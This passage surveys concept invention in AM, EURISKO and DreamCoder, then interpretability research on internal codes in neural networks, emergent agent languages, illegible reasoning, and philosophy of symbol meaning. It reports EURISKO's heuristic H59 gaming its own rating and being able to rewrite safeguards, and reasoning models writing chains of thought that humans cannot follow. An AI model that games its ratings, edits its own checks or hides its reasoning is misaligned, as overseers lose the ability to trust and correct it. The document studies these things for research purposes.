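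*DreamCoder* evaluates its new functions by the problems they help to solve. Much earlier, Douglas Lenat wrote AM, a program that looked for interesting concepts without a list of problems. He described it in his 1976 thesis at Stanford University. AM started with about a hundred concepts from elementary set theory and many heuristics, or rules of thumb. Some heuristics suggested what to do next, such as finding examples of a concept or generalising it. Others rated the results. AM ranked its possible tasks by rating and always worked on the highest.

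AM stored each concept as a record with several entries, including a definition. Lenat (1983) explains in *EURISKO* that the definition was a short piece of Lisp code that tested whether something was an example of the concept. The code for "set of sets", for instance, checked that an object was a set and that each of its members was also a set. AM could create "list of lists" by replacing "set" with "list" in this code. It created the record without first establishing whether the new code would describe anything useful, then looked for examples and patterns.

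AM's best-known discovery was the natural numbers. It had a recursive test for whether two lists were equal, which in outline was:

```
equal(x, y): yes if both are empty, and no if only one is;
             otherwise, check that their first items are equal
             and that equal(rest of x, rest of y) gives yes
```

AM generalised this test by removing the comparison of the first items. The new test accepts [a, b, c] and [d, e, f] because it checks only whether the lists have the same length. AM then searched for a standard form that would make any two collections of the same length identical, and replaced every item with the same marker. A collection of three markers could then serve as the number 3.

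In a couple of hours, AM defined about 300 new concepts, roughly half of them, including prime numbers, well known in mathematics. It also conjectured that every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in exactly one way, but it did not prove its conjectures. As its definitions grew from a few lines to half a page, changing them produced fewer useful concepts.

### EURISKO

Lenat believed that AM stopped producing new ideas because it could not create heuristics for the new subjects it had reached. In its successor, EURISKO, each heuristic was a concept too, so heuristics could modify one another. His first attempts failed because the "if" and "then" parts of a heuristic each contained a large block of code, and random changes to such a block almost always made it useless.

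Over six years he divided these blocks into many smaller entries, called slots, such as one for a quick test of relevance and another for what to print at the end. The average length of the code in a slot fell from 60 lines to 3, and modified heuristics began to work again. The slots were also concepts, so EURISKO could add new types of slot. In its work on computer chips, the slot for a device's parts became overcrowded. A heuristic detected this, and the program replaced the slot with separate ones for gates, wires and other kinds of part. These invented symbols changed how the program described all later devices.

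In mathematics, EURISKO started with about 200 concepts. After 500 hours it had considered another thousand and rated 200 of them interesting, and people who inspected those 200 later agreed. They included 11 valuable heuristics and 7 useful types of slot. But Lenat reported no powerful new heuristics specific to set theory or number theory, and suggested that people had already explored those fields too thoroughly.

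EURISKO also formed a concept about its own programming language, Lisp, which has two tests of equality. EQ checks whether two things are the same item in memory, and EQUAL checks whether they have the same contents, so two separate copies of a list are EQUAL but not EQ. EURISKO defined the class of things that can be EQUAL without being EQ, and then the class of everything else, which Lisp programmers call atoms. Once it had this concept, it began to change atoms in ways that destroyed its own working environment.

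One of the first heuristics that EURISKO created, H59, quickly reached a worth of 999 on a scale of 0 to 1,000. Lenat could not at first see why it was so valuable. By monitoring it, he found that H59 unfairly raised its own rating by adding its name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a promising conjecture. Lenat had neither foreseen nor wanted this behaviour, but the heuristics could change any of EURISKO's code, including safeguards against it, so he eventually put a small amount of code where they could not modify it.

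EURISKO's most famous success was in a war game in which players design fleets of spaceships. Most entrants in a 1981 national tournament brought about 20 large ships. EURISKO won with 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. It won again with a different fleet in 1982, after the organisers had changed the rules. Many of its ideas exploited peculiarities of the game. For example, a hit on the crew reduced its size to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed a crew of 99 and gave them 101, so that the first hit left 100, which was still enough.

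Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and EURISKO 40%, and wrote that neither could have won without the other. He reviewed the program's results about every 12 hours of running time, removed heuristics he considered bad and rewarded those he liked.

### How much did AM and EURISKO discover?

Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used Lenat's program AM to criticise artificial intelligence researchers for building impressive programs without clearly explaining the theory behind them. They found some of AM's techniques obscure. Such obscurity matters because a single complicated heuristic can contain much of the knowledge that a program appears to discover. Lenat's thesis listed more than 240 heuristics, but he later said that the code combined some of them, leaving about 150, some very big. He maintained that the control structure worked as he had described and that the complexity was in the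 rules.

In 1983, Lenat explained AM's success by arguing that it was searching through short Lisp programs rather than mathematical concepts. Elementary mathematics is so closely related to Lisp that a small change to a useful definition often produces another useful definition. He concluded that AM's success looked "much more like a fluke". In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and Brown developed this into a general argument about the importance of how a program represents its concepts, and asked where the meaning of those concepts lies.

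This explanation is plausible and fits the failure of the early heuristics, but researchers could have tested it by running AM with equivalent definitions in a language less suited to mathematics, or with some of its heuristics removed. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich complained in 1987 that nobody had done such follow-up studies. He called AM a success because its behaviour was interesting and novel, but a methodological failure because the causes of that behaviour remained unclear.

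Ken Haase observed in *Discovery Systems* (1987) that AM had seemed to promise automated mathematicians, but none had appeared. His program Cyrano, a reimplementation of EURISKO, also started from operations on sets and reached the concept of number. This makes it less likely that AM's result depended on a hidden trick in Lenat's code, although Cyrano shared much of AM's design. In *Learning from am* (1991), Ritchie still found very little research that built on AM.

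For decades outsiders could not settle these questions by examining the programs, because Lenat said he had kept no copies. White_Flame, in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, recounts how people found the source code in November 2023, after Lenat's death. Lenat's thesis named AM's files, and a search for those names led to a public archive of old Stanford files that had been password-protected during his lifetime. Another user has since run EURISKO on a modern version of its original programming system "with almost no changes".

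The code exists and runs, so there was a working program, but this does not yet confirm the discoveries. At least one of the AM files is much newer than the others, so the files may not match the 1976 program exactly. Lenat's later work on EURISKO at Xerox may be lost. A convincing test would start from the original concepts, record every human intervention and compare the results with the published ones.

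### Is a definable concept ever new?

A sceptic can object that none of these programs invented anything, because the designers supplied every concept along with the language. Whatever a program defines is an expression in the language its designers gave it. That language could already express "father or mother" before the program produced p1, and "nth largest" before DreamCoder built it.

These concepts are new even though the language could already express them, because having a language is different from having worked out what to say in it. If being expressible ruled out being new, no book written since the invention of the alphabet would be new, since every book is one of the possible sequences of letters.

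The family example shows how large this difference can be. Nine people make 81 ordered pairs, counting each person paired with themselves. Any set of these pairs is a possible relation, so p1 could have stood for any of 2⁸¹, or about 2.4 × 10²⁴, relations. A language that can name each person can express all of these relations, and the designers did not choose "parent" from among them.

Defining new functions can also make a solution practical to find, even though it doesn't expand what the language can express. Suppose a program has ten functions to choose from at each step, and the solution to a problem takes 30 steps. There are 10³⁰ programs of that length, and a machine that tested a billion each second would need about 32 trillion years to test them all. If the program first adds five functions to its library, and the solution then takes only five steps, there are 15⁵, or 759,375, possibilities.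 The same machine could test them in less than a thousandth of a second.

The new functions can also make a search longer. A five-step problem that needs none of them now has 759,375 candidates instead of 100,000. A library full of useless functions would slow down every search, so DreamCoder's objective counts the size of the library as well as the size of the solutions. Lenat made a similar point about chip design, where about one in 500 plausible candidates was interesting. He thought the task would have been unsuitable for the computers of the 1980s if only one in a billion had been.

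The objection is more convincing as a point about degree, since a program contributes less by finding a concept that is close to its starting terms. Lenat himself attached little significance to AM's discovery of arithmetic because AM already had the concept of a bag, a collection that can contain the same item several times, and bags are the natural way to represent the inputs of arithmetic functions. Similarly, the metarule for a chain of two relations starts a program closer to the concept "grandparent". To judge an invention, one has to know what the designers supplied and how many alternatives the search had to reject.

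Some concepts lie outside a program's language. Without recursion, no finite set of rules about fathers and mothers can define "ancestor" for families of any depth, because each rule covers a fixed number of generations. Even when the language can express a concept, the program's experience may provide no evidence for it. Lenat pointed out that a program that experiments in a simulation of Newton's physics might rediscover Newton's laws, but not Einstein's. The program could write down Einstein's equations, but no experiment would favor them, because Newton's predictions would always be right in that simulation.

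## Internal codes that trained networks develop

AM, EURISKO and DreamCoder stored each concept they formed as a piece of code, so people could look it up and read it. A trained neural network keeps no such list. It has its weights and its activations, which are the numbers its units produce while it processes an input. If the network has formed symbols, people have to find them among those numbers. Four tests help to decide whether a pattern of activations is a symbol:

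1. **It recurs.** The same pattern appears whenever the same thing matters, even in quite different inputs.
2. **It combines.** The network puts it together with other patterns to form new ones.
3. **It stands for something**, such as a number, a word or a place in a sequence.
4. **Later steps depend on it.** If someone changes the pattern, the output changes to match.

A pattern can pass the third test by accident. In a network that tells cats from dogs in photographs, some activations will probably rise with the picture's brightness, but the network may never use them. Only an experiment can show whether a pattern passes the fourth test.

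### Addition on a circle

The best-understood case is a small network that Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained to add modulo 113 and then reverse-engineered in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). Addition modulo 113 works like a clock with 113 hours. The sum of 100 and 50 is 150, which is 37 past a full turn, so the answer is 37. The network received each number as an arbitrary token, with no indication that 5 comes after 4, and training rewarded only right answers.

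The network came to represent each number as a position on a circle. For a whole number k, called a frequency, the number a lies at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. The network stores the cosine and sine of this angle, and adds two numbers by adding their angles:

```
cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
```

The circle takes care of the clock arithmetic. With k = 1, the number 100 is 100/113 of a turn and 50 is 50/113, which together make one full turn and 37/113 of another. The network then gives every possible answer c a score, which in simplified form is

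score(c) = cos(w₁(a + b − c)) + cos(w₂(a + b − c)) + …

with one term for each frequency. If c is the right answer, a + b − c is either 0 or 113. Every angle is then zero or a whole number of turns, so every cosine has its highest possible value, 1. Any other c scores lower.

One frequency would be enough in principle, but the right answer would score only slightly higher than some wrong ones. With k = 1, an answer that is off by one scores 0.998, against 1 for the right answer. If the network also uses k = 40, the second term adds −0.61 to that wrong answer, so its total is 0.39, against 2 for the right answer. The second term is also close to 1 for answers that are off by 48 or 65, but the first term is −0.89 for those.

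Nanda and his colleagues found five frequencies in their main network. The matrix that produces the scores responds to about ten independent patterns, which match the cosines and sines of those five. They also replaced parts of the network with the formula. This did not hurt performance and sometimes improved it, possibly because the exact formula lacks the network's leftover noise.

Some of that noise came from an earlier solution, in which the network had memorised its training examples. Much later, it suddenly began to answer new examples correctly, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that the parts responsible for the general method formed before the jump, while the memorised answers still interfered with it, so the test score alone gave no sign that they were forming.

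Nobody specified or foresaw this method, which researchers call the "clock", and training does not always produce it. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) describes an alternative that researchers named the "pizza", and notes that one network can run several methods in parallel. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), changing the training settings can produce a different circuit. People now understand the clock method, and it gives the answers the network's designers wanted.

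### Variables in a language model

Modular addition is a toy problem, but in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) looked for symbols in Llama3-70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters. They gave it short patterns of random words that followed one of two rules. Under the rule ABA, the first word returns at the end, so after "dog tree dog" and "blue seven blue", the model should continue "cup river" with "cup". Under the rule ABB, the second word repeats, so the answer would be "river". The model completed 95% of the patterns correctly.

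The researchers traced the answer to three groups of attention heads, the parts of the network that move information from one position in the text to another:

1. The first group works on the last word of each example. It finds the earlier word that matches and records whether that word came first or second, so "dog" becomes, in effect, "A".
2. The second group works at the end of the text. It uses the earlier examples to predict that the next item is an A.
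3. The third group finds the word that plays the role of A in the unfinished example, which is "cup".

The last step is what an ordinary program does when it looks up the value of a variable.

To test this account, the researchers copied activations from one text into another. Suppose the first text follows ABA and ends with "cup river", and the second follows ABB and ends with "river cup". The right answer to both is "cup". If a head carried only the word "cup", copying its activations from the second text to the first would change nothing. If it carries the role B, the model should answer "river", which is wrong for both texts. In the first two groups, the researchers found heads that pushed the model toward this answer. When they switched off the most important heads in any of the three groups, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. With the least important heads in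 the same layers, they had to switch off nearly all of them to get the same effect.

The evidence is limited because the copying experiments used only one type of task and 20 texts, all of which the model had answered correctly. The "variables" keep some trace of the particular words, so they are not perfectly abstract. Yang and his colleagues suggest this could explain why language models sometimes reason better about some subjects than about others.

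Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, asked what makes a network develop such variables. They trained small networks from scratch on the same type of pattern. They then averaged the activations at the last word of the example, once for each role, and exchanged the averages:

z ← z − e(A) + e(B)

Here z is the network's state at that word, and e(A) and e(B) are the averages. If the network uses the role, its answer should switch to the one that the other rule requires. The share of answers that switched depended heavily on the training data:

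| Training data | Answers that switched |
|---|---|
| 200 different examples | almost none |
| 100,000 different examples | 100% |
| 100 words, 2 rules | 5% |
| 100 words, 10 rules | 95% |
| Every word appears in both roles | 98% |
| Every word always has the same role | almost none |

The networks in the last row still did well on ordinary tests. If "dog" is always an A, a network can recognise the rule from that word alone, without a general representation of a role. When Li and Webb reversed the roles, networks trained this way on 100 words failed. Some networks with small vocabularies did develop the variables, but only long after they had learned to give the right answers.

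The architecture mattered much less. Even a plain network without attention heads switched its answer every time. The people who choose the training data can therefore influence whether a network forms symbols, but they don't design the symbols or determine the whole mechanism. Li and Webb's networks developed the first group of heads but not the other two, and applied the rule by a different method.

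### Words that a model does not say

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic reported a way to find a much wider range of internal codes. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied several Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the network's state at one layer affects the words it might produce now or later. They averaged this effect over a thousand texts:

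J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(layer)

Here h(layer) is the state at that layer and h(final) is the state at the last layer, at the same position in the text or a later one. The result gives each word in the model's vocabulary a direction. A state that points strongly in the direction for "spider" tends to make the model output "spider" at some point.

A model may use a word internally without ever writing it. Asked to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. The lens shows "spider" in its middle layers, although the word is in neither the question nor the answer. The researchers measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" directions the model's internal state contained, then swapped the two amounts and changed nothing else. The model then answered 6. Across 50 similar questions, such swaps produced the answer that fit the swapped-in word 70% of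 the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

The model can also use the same internal word in different calculations. When the researchers replaced "France" with "China", the model gave China's capital, language and continent in answer to questions about each. In a broader test with countries, months, animals and numbers, however, the replacement worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked poorly for number words, perhaps because the model represents small numbers in some other way.

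A model can rely on a pattern for one task but not for another. When Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish, the lens showed "Spanish" whatever the task. Swapping this pattern for the "French" one made the model name Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language. But when it had to continue the passage after the same swap, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

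Anthropic invited commentary on the research from the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, whose theory of consciousness inspired it. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), they warn that the estimate of about 25 active words at a time may overstate how many ideas the model holds, since several words can belong to one idea.

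Neel Nanda, who had worked on the modular-addition network and now leads a team at Google DeepMind, tried to replicate the findings on another model, Qwen 3.6 27B. Nanda reports that the core claims held up but that the experiments on poetry and arithmetic failed, possibly because of his team's errors or because the model was weaker. In questions with a hidden intermediate step, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. This matters because, if the directions for "France" and "Paris" are simply similar, swapping France for another country would partly swap the capital too and would not reveal a separate step.

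Gurnee and colleagues tested whether Sonnet 4.5 works out the intermediate concept before the answer. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. This is good evidence that Sonnet 4.5 does work in that order, but less capable models may not.

Most of these words hardly count as invented. People supplied the word "spider" and the texts about spiders, and the network formed only the internal pattern. Nanda's team found a more original candidate in Qwen, where the lens showed Chinese expressions for "what does this mean" after ambiguous sentences such as "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat." When the team suppressed these patterns, the model missed the pun more often and, in one example, praised the nutritional value of eggs. The patterns seem to represent a step in the model's own processing.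 The team calls the result preliminary and used only two hand-picked texts for each type of ambiguity.

### The network's code or the analyst's?

Such patterns may come from the method of analysis rather than the network. The Jacobian lens ranks the words in a vocabulary, so it returns words for any state, even one that has nothing to do with words. It can also miss concepts that take more than one token to express.

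*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that earlier studies of networks that learned modular multiplication used a mathematical tool suited to addition. Those studies had found a confusing mixture of all frequencies, which suggested that the networks used a method harder to interpret than the one for addition. The paper examines a newly trained network that multiplies modulo 113, as if on a clock with 113 hours. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 on this clock, and multiplying powers means adding their exponents. For instance, 9 × 27 is 3² × 3³, or 3⁵, which is 243, or 17 on the clock. When the numbers are arranged by exponent instead of by size, only a few frequencies remain, and the network turns out to multiply by adding exponents on a circle.

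The code appeared only when someone chose the right arrangement, which the sceptic could take as proof of the point, but that choice did not alter the network. Most arrangements reveal nothing, so one that reduces a mass of numbers to a few frequencies probably reflects something the network does.

Causal tests give stronger evidence that these patterns are not arbitrary. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the theory predicted that the model would move toward an answer that was wrong for both texts, and it did. An arbitrary pattern would be unlikely to have this effect. Gurnee and colleagues also identified concepts by a second method that did not use the lens, then split each concept's pattern into a part the lens could describe and a remainder. The first part typically accounted for only 10 to 15% of the pattern's variation, but swapping it changed the answer to match the new concept in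 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when the researchers prevented the swap from affecting the first part.

Even with these tests, the findings depend partly on the analyst. An intervention can put a network into a state that it would never enter by itself, so the network's response may reveal little about how it normally works. The analyst also makes some arbitrary choices when describing the network. In the modular-addition network, for example, the analyst chooses where on the network's circle to start measuring angles. A different starting point would change the cosines and sines but not the calculation.

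| Pattern | Recurs? | Combines? | Stands for | Do later steps depend on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angles in the modular-addition network | yes | yes, two angles give a third | a number | yes |
| Roles in Llama3-70B | mostly, with traces of the word | yes, but shown only in short patterns | a place in a pattern | yes |
| Unspoken words in Sonnet 4.5 | yes | often | roughly what the word means | for reasoning and reports, but often not for routine tasks |

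### Codes between agents

Networks can also develop codes to communicate with one another. In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (2017), Kottur, Moura and colleagues had two agents play a game in which they had to exchange information to complete a task. Earlier studies had reported that agents in such games invented languages that people could interpret. Kottur's team found that most of the invented languages worked almost perfectly, but people could not interpret them, and they were not compositional, which means that the parts of a message did not combine to give the meaning of the whole.

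Suppose two agents have to identify objects in four colours and four shapes. They could use eight signals, one for each colour and one for each shape, and send two at a time. But if they have 16 signals, they can give each object its own, as if "red square" were "blip" and "red circle" were "zog". Both codes earn the maximum score, so the game does not reward the first more. Signals in the second code recur, stand for something and affect what the other agent does, but they do not combine. Kottur and his colleagues got more human-like languages by restricting how the agents could communicate.

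In the same year, Mike Lewis and colleagues at Facebook trained agents to negotiate over books, hats and balls. The agents first learned to imitate human negotiators, then practised negotiating to earn points. When both agents kept learning from each other, their messages drifted from English into repetitive strings such as "balls have zero to me to me to me". The points depended only on the deal, so the agents didn't need to write normal English to earn them. The researchers wanted agents that could negotiate with people, so they stopped training one agent once it had learned to imitate humans and let only the other keep learning.

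Facebook's researchers changed a training procedure that gave them unusable text. Some news reports wrongly claimed that the company had shut down an AI in alarm because it had invented a secret language. The repeated words may have carried some information, such as how many balls an agent wanted, but the study did not establish this. The strings recurred, but there is little evidence that they passed the other three tests.

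### Reasoning text that people find hard to read

Many recent language models write out their reasoning before they answer. If training rewards only the final answer, the model can word its reasoning in any way, as Facebook's negotiating programs could word their messages. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model R1-Zero, trained this way, mixed languages and was often hard to read. For the later model R1, the company added a reward for staying in one language and found that this slightly lowered performance.

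Arun Jose examined 14 reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025). Many of them, though not Claude, produced passages that neither people nor other AI models could follow, and then gave a readable answer. When he let a model use only the legible parts of its reasoning, accuracy fell by 53%. This suggests that the answers depended on the illegible passages, although the cuts also made the text unfamiliar to the model, which could lower accuracy by itself. When he generated many answers to the same question, those with less legible reasoning were not correct more often. The passages may pass the fourth test, but nobody has established that particular strings in them have stable meanings or combine. Some may be a harmless by-product of training.

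Written reasoning can partly replace internal codes. Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the strongest unspoken words in Sonnet 4.5 while it solved school mathematics problems. Its performance fell much less when it could write out the steps than when it had to answer at once, presumably because it could keep the intermediate results in the text. Nanda expects larger models to do more of their reasoning internally, where people cannot read it directly, and considers tools such as the Jacobian lens a useful backup. He is less sure that these tools will work on models that reason in vectors instead of words, because long training of that kind may move the internal codes away from human language.

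## What a symbol means when no programmer defined it

By changing a pattern inside a network, researchers can find out whether later steps depend on it. It is harder to establish what the pattern means, or what gives it that meaning. The invented predicate p1 is an easier case to start with, because anyone can read its definition. A program formed it while learning to identify grandparents, and people read it as "parent". One argument about such symbols goes as follows:

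1. A program's symbols mean what people assign to them.
2. Nobody assigned a meaning to an invented symbol.
3. So an invented symbol either means nothing or has a meaning that does not come from people.

Philosophers say a symbol has derived meaning if it means something only because people use or interpret it in a certain way, as ink on a page does. Original meaning would not depend on anyone's interpretation, and many people think human thoughts have it.

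Premise 1 fits ordinary variables well. In a billing program, `price` stands for what a customer pays because a programmer chose to use it that way. Premise 2 is open to question, because a meaning can come from people without anyone having assigned it. Nobody assigned a meaning to the combination `price + tax`, but it stands for an amount of money because its parts do. Similarly, p1 is defined as "father or mother", and people decided what `father` and `mother` stand for. This explanation covers only symbols that a program defines using terms people supplied, and the codes inside a trained network have no such definition.

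### "Parent" or "guardian"

A meaning that comes about in this way can be ambiguous. In the family from which the program learned p1, f is the mother of h, and d is f's cousin. Suppose that every parent in that family was also their children's only legal guardian, apart from the other parent. Both "parent" and "guardian" then fit p1 in every training case. Later f moves abroad, and a court makes d the guardian of h:

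| Pair | Parent and child? | Guardian and child? |
|---|---|---|
| All eight pairs in the training data | yes | yes |
| f and h, after the court's decision | yes | no |
| d and h, after the court's decision | no | yes |

Suppose the program now gets its facts from school forms. A clerk who needs to know whom to phone writes d's name in the box for the mother. The program receives mother(d, h) and derives p1(d, h), which is false if p1 means "parent" but true if it means "guardian".

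The definition of p1 does not settle what p1 means, because the same question arises about `mother`, which the programmer and the clerk used for different relations. The training cases do not settle it either, since both readings fit all of them and would also fit a million more families of the same type.

### Symbols, rules and perception

Newell and Simon would reject premise 1. Designation, as they defined it, depends only on what the system can do with an expression, so nobody has to assign a meaning. They also required that a symbol be able to designate any expression, so a program can use a new name such as p1 for anything. They proposed that a system of this type has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action".

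By their definition, p1 designates a relation, because the program's answers about grandparents depend on which pairs p1 links. But the program has access only to its stored facts, so it behaves the same whether d is actually the mother of h or a clerk merely recorded her as the mother. Designation therefore connects p1 only to the records, and p1 could equally mean "parent" or "guardian".

The philosopher John Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, argued that running a program is never enough for understanding. He imagined himself locked in a room with a large supply of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and rules in English for which characters to hand out in response to which others. He identifies the characters only by their shapes. The people outside pass in what they regard as stories and questions, and they regard what he hands out as answers. The answers are as good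 as a native speaker's, but Searle does not understand a word of them. He concluded that a computer running the same rules does not understand Chinese either, because it has nothing that he lacks.

Some researchers at Berkeley replied to Searle that the whole system, including the rules and the scratch paper, understands Chinese even if the man inside does not. Searle answered that the man could memorise everything and work outdoors, and he still would not understand Chinese. Researchers at Yale proposed putting the computer in a robot with a camera and limbs. Searle answered that the man would not know which characters came from the camera or which ones moved the limbs. Searle accepted that machines can think, since he regarded the brain as a machine, but he denied that a program alone could make them think.

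Searle holds that a computer's symbols have meaning only for the people who program or use it. On this view, neither p1 nor `father` means anything to the program, so it makes no difference that the program invented p1. The view also affects premise 2, because users as well as programmers can give a symbol meaning. Nobody had given p1 a meaning when the program formed it, but a genealogist who reads it as "parent" gives it one, and the clerk who reads it as "guardian" gives it another.

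Searle's answer to the Berkeley reply assumes that if the man does not understand something, nothing he has memorised can understand it either. His opponents dispute that assumption. Even if Searle is right about understanding, people still need to know whether the program will apply p1 to f or to d, and that depends on its code and records.

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how symbols that a program handles only by their shapes could get their meaning from anything except other meaningless symbols, a question known as the symbol grounding problem. *Representation in Dynamical Systems* (2021) compares the problem to learning Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. According to *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022), Harnad held that some symbols must get their meaning from a relation to the outside world, so that they mean something to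 the system itself, unlike the words in a book, which mean nothing to the book.

Harnad was more hopeful than Searle. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) explains that Searle's criticism covers neural networks as well as symbolic programs, whereas Harnad's problem concerned only symbolic programs. Harnad thought that combining symbolic programs with neural networks could solve it. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) summarises his solution. A system first forms iconic representations, which are analogue copies of its sensory input, and then reduces them to categorical representations. Together, the two kinds of representation ground a basic set of symbols, which the system can combine to build all the others. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), Harnad points out that words do not resemble the things they stand for. If they did, there would be no grounding problem and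 no need to detect the features that distinguish one type of thing from another.

On Harnad's account, p1 is a combined symbol, so perception grounds it only if perception also grounds `father` and `mother`. A program that receives typed facts has no perception, and its predicates are like entries in the Chinese dictionary. A camera would help a great deal with "red" or "tall", but less with `father` and `mother`. It might show an adult bringing a child to school every morning, but that adult could be a guardian or a parent.

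### Interpretation and function

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used a vending machine to argue that meaning depends on what something is for. The machine is built to detect American quarters and enters a certain internal state when it accepts one. If a worthless metal disc triggers that state, the machine has made a mistake. Now suppose someone ships the machine, unchanged, to Panama, where a local coin has the same weight, size and metal as a quarter. If the new owner chose the machine because it accepts these coins, the same state now means that a Panamanian coin has been inserted, and accepting an American quarter is a mistake.

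Many philosophers accept this about vending machines but think that human thoughts have original meaning. Dennett disagreed, arguing that natural selection designed people much as engineers design machines, so the meaning of human thoughts also depends on how one interprets that design. He held that when two interpretations have equally good support, no deeper fact makes one of them correct. On this view, p1(d, h) is a mistake in a genealogist's program but correct in a program that a school uses to find out who can give consent. If a program has no settled use, p1 may have no definite meaning in the new case.

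Ruth Millikan also explains meaning by function, but she thinks a thing's history usually determines its function fairly exactly. Millikan (1989) defines a "derived proper function" in a way that fits invented symbols well. An item has one if it comes from an earlier device with its own function, which that device normally performs by producing items of this type. The learning program's function is to find short rules that give the right answers, and it does this partly by producing predicates. The derived function of p1 is then to link the people whom the rule for "grandparent" needs, even though nobody assigned it that function.

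Millikan's theory gives more weight to how a system uses a representation than to how the representation arose, as the lecture notes *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"* explain. *Teleosemantics* (2016) illustrates this with a monkey's alarm call, which means whatever makes the other monkeys' response appropriate. The part of the program that responds to p1 is the rule for "grandparent", so we have to find out what made that rule's answers right during training. If people compiled the correct answers from birth registers, parenthood made them right, even though guardianship would have matched them every time. p1 then means "parent", and p1(d, h) is an error. If people used lists of guardians instead, p1 means "guardian".

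Millikan and Dennett disagree about what p1 means when nobody remembers where the list came from. For Millikan, p1 still has the meaning its history gave it. In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, she warns against confusing missing evidence about the past with a past that was indefinite. She accepts that what selection or learning favoured can be vague, though she expects the vagueness to be limited. If the people who wrote the list asked families "whose child is this?" and never thought about guardians, the history may favour neither reading.

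| Philosopher or theory | Does p1 mean anything before someone interprets it? | What decides between "parent" and "guardian"? |
|---|---|---|
| Newell and Simon | yes | nothing, if the program has access only to records |
| Searle | no | the person who reads it |
| Harnad | only if perception grounds `father` and `mother` | the features that the system detects, which may fit both |
| Dennett | no, its meaning depends on interpretation | its use, and sometimes nothing |
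| Millikan | yes | what made it successful in the past |

Millikan's account is probably the most useful of these for invented symbols, because it explains how a program can misapply a symbol that nobody defined. It also shows that the argument's conclusion leaves out the possibility that people can give a symbol its meaning without choosing that meaning. They did this for p1 through the predicates they supplied and the answers they marked as correct, so its meaning may be indefinite in cases they never considered.

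### Ontological crises

This matters when someone writes a goal using such terms. Suppose the school's program may hand over a child only to a "parent", and the programmer has connected that word to p1. After the court's decision, it is no longer clear how the rule applies to h. A whole goal can become unclear in the same way if a program replaces its model of the world. The results on agents that preserve their own utility functions rest on the assumption that terms such as "parcel" keep referring to the same things.

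De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called this an ontological crisis. An agent's ontology here is the set of states and objects in its model. In de Blanc's first example, an agent's goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model whose basic objects don't include atoms, its goal is no longer well defined.

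Programmers can avoid the problem by defining the goal entirely by the agent's inputs, such as a reward signal, since those stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because programmers care about the outside world, and an agent might manipulate a signal that only stands in for that world.

In his worked example, an agent's old model represents a corridor as four squares in a row, and the agent's goal is to stand on the rightmost one. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares.

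De Blanc's method finds a translation φ that gives, for each new square, the probability that it corresponds to each old one. The value of a new square s is then the average value of the old squares t, weighted by these probabilities:

U_new(s) = Σ φ(t | s) · U_old(t)

To find φ, the method also uses a translation in the opposite direction. It starts on a new square, translates to the old model, takes a step there and translates back. The result should match what the new model predicts for the same step. The method makes this comparison for both actions and in both directions, compares what the agent would see, and adds up all the mismatches. A search program then adjusts the two translations little by little to make the total as small as possible. De Blanc ran it ten times from random starting points, and the best result was:

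| New square | Corresponds to old square | Value for the goal "right-hand end" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 |

The agent therefore goes to the new right-hand end, as most people would expect. De Blanc admits that one could also, a little less plausibly, have it stop one square short, because the corridor is longer than in the old model. Stopping there would be right if the programmer had meant "three steps from the left-hand end", which was also the right-hand end in that model.

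The ambiguity is worse for a goal in the middle. Old square 3 was both the third from the left and the second from the right. If the agent's goal had been to stand there, this translation would give a value of 1 to new square 4, the second from the right, and about 0.5 to new square 3, the third from the left. The agent would go to square 4, although nothing in the old model shows that the programmer meant to count from the right. As with "parent" and "guardian", the two descriptions referred to the same thing in every old case but to different things in a new one.

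De Blanc described the method as ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, and the calculation becomes impractical when there are many. The search can also stop at a translation that is not the best, as it did in some of his ten runs. He assumed that the agent's sensors and actions stay the same, and he left open what to do if they change.

### Ontology identification

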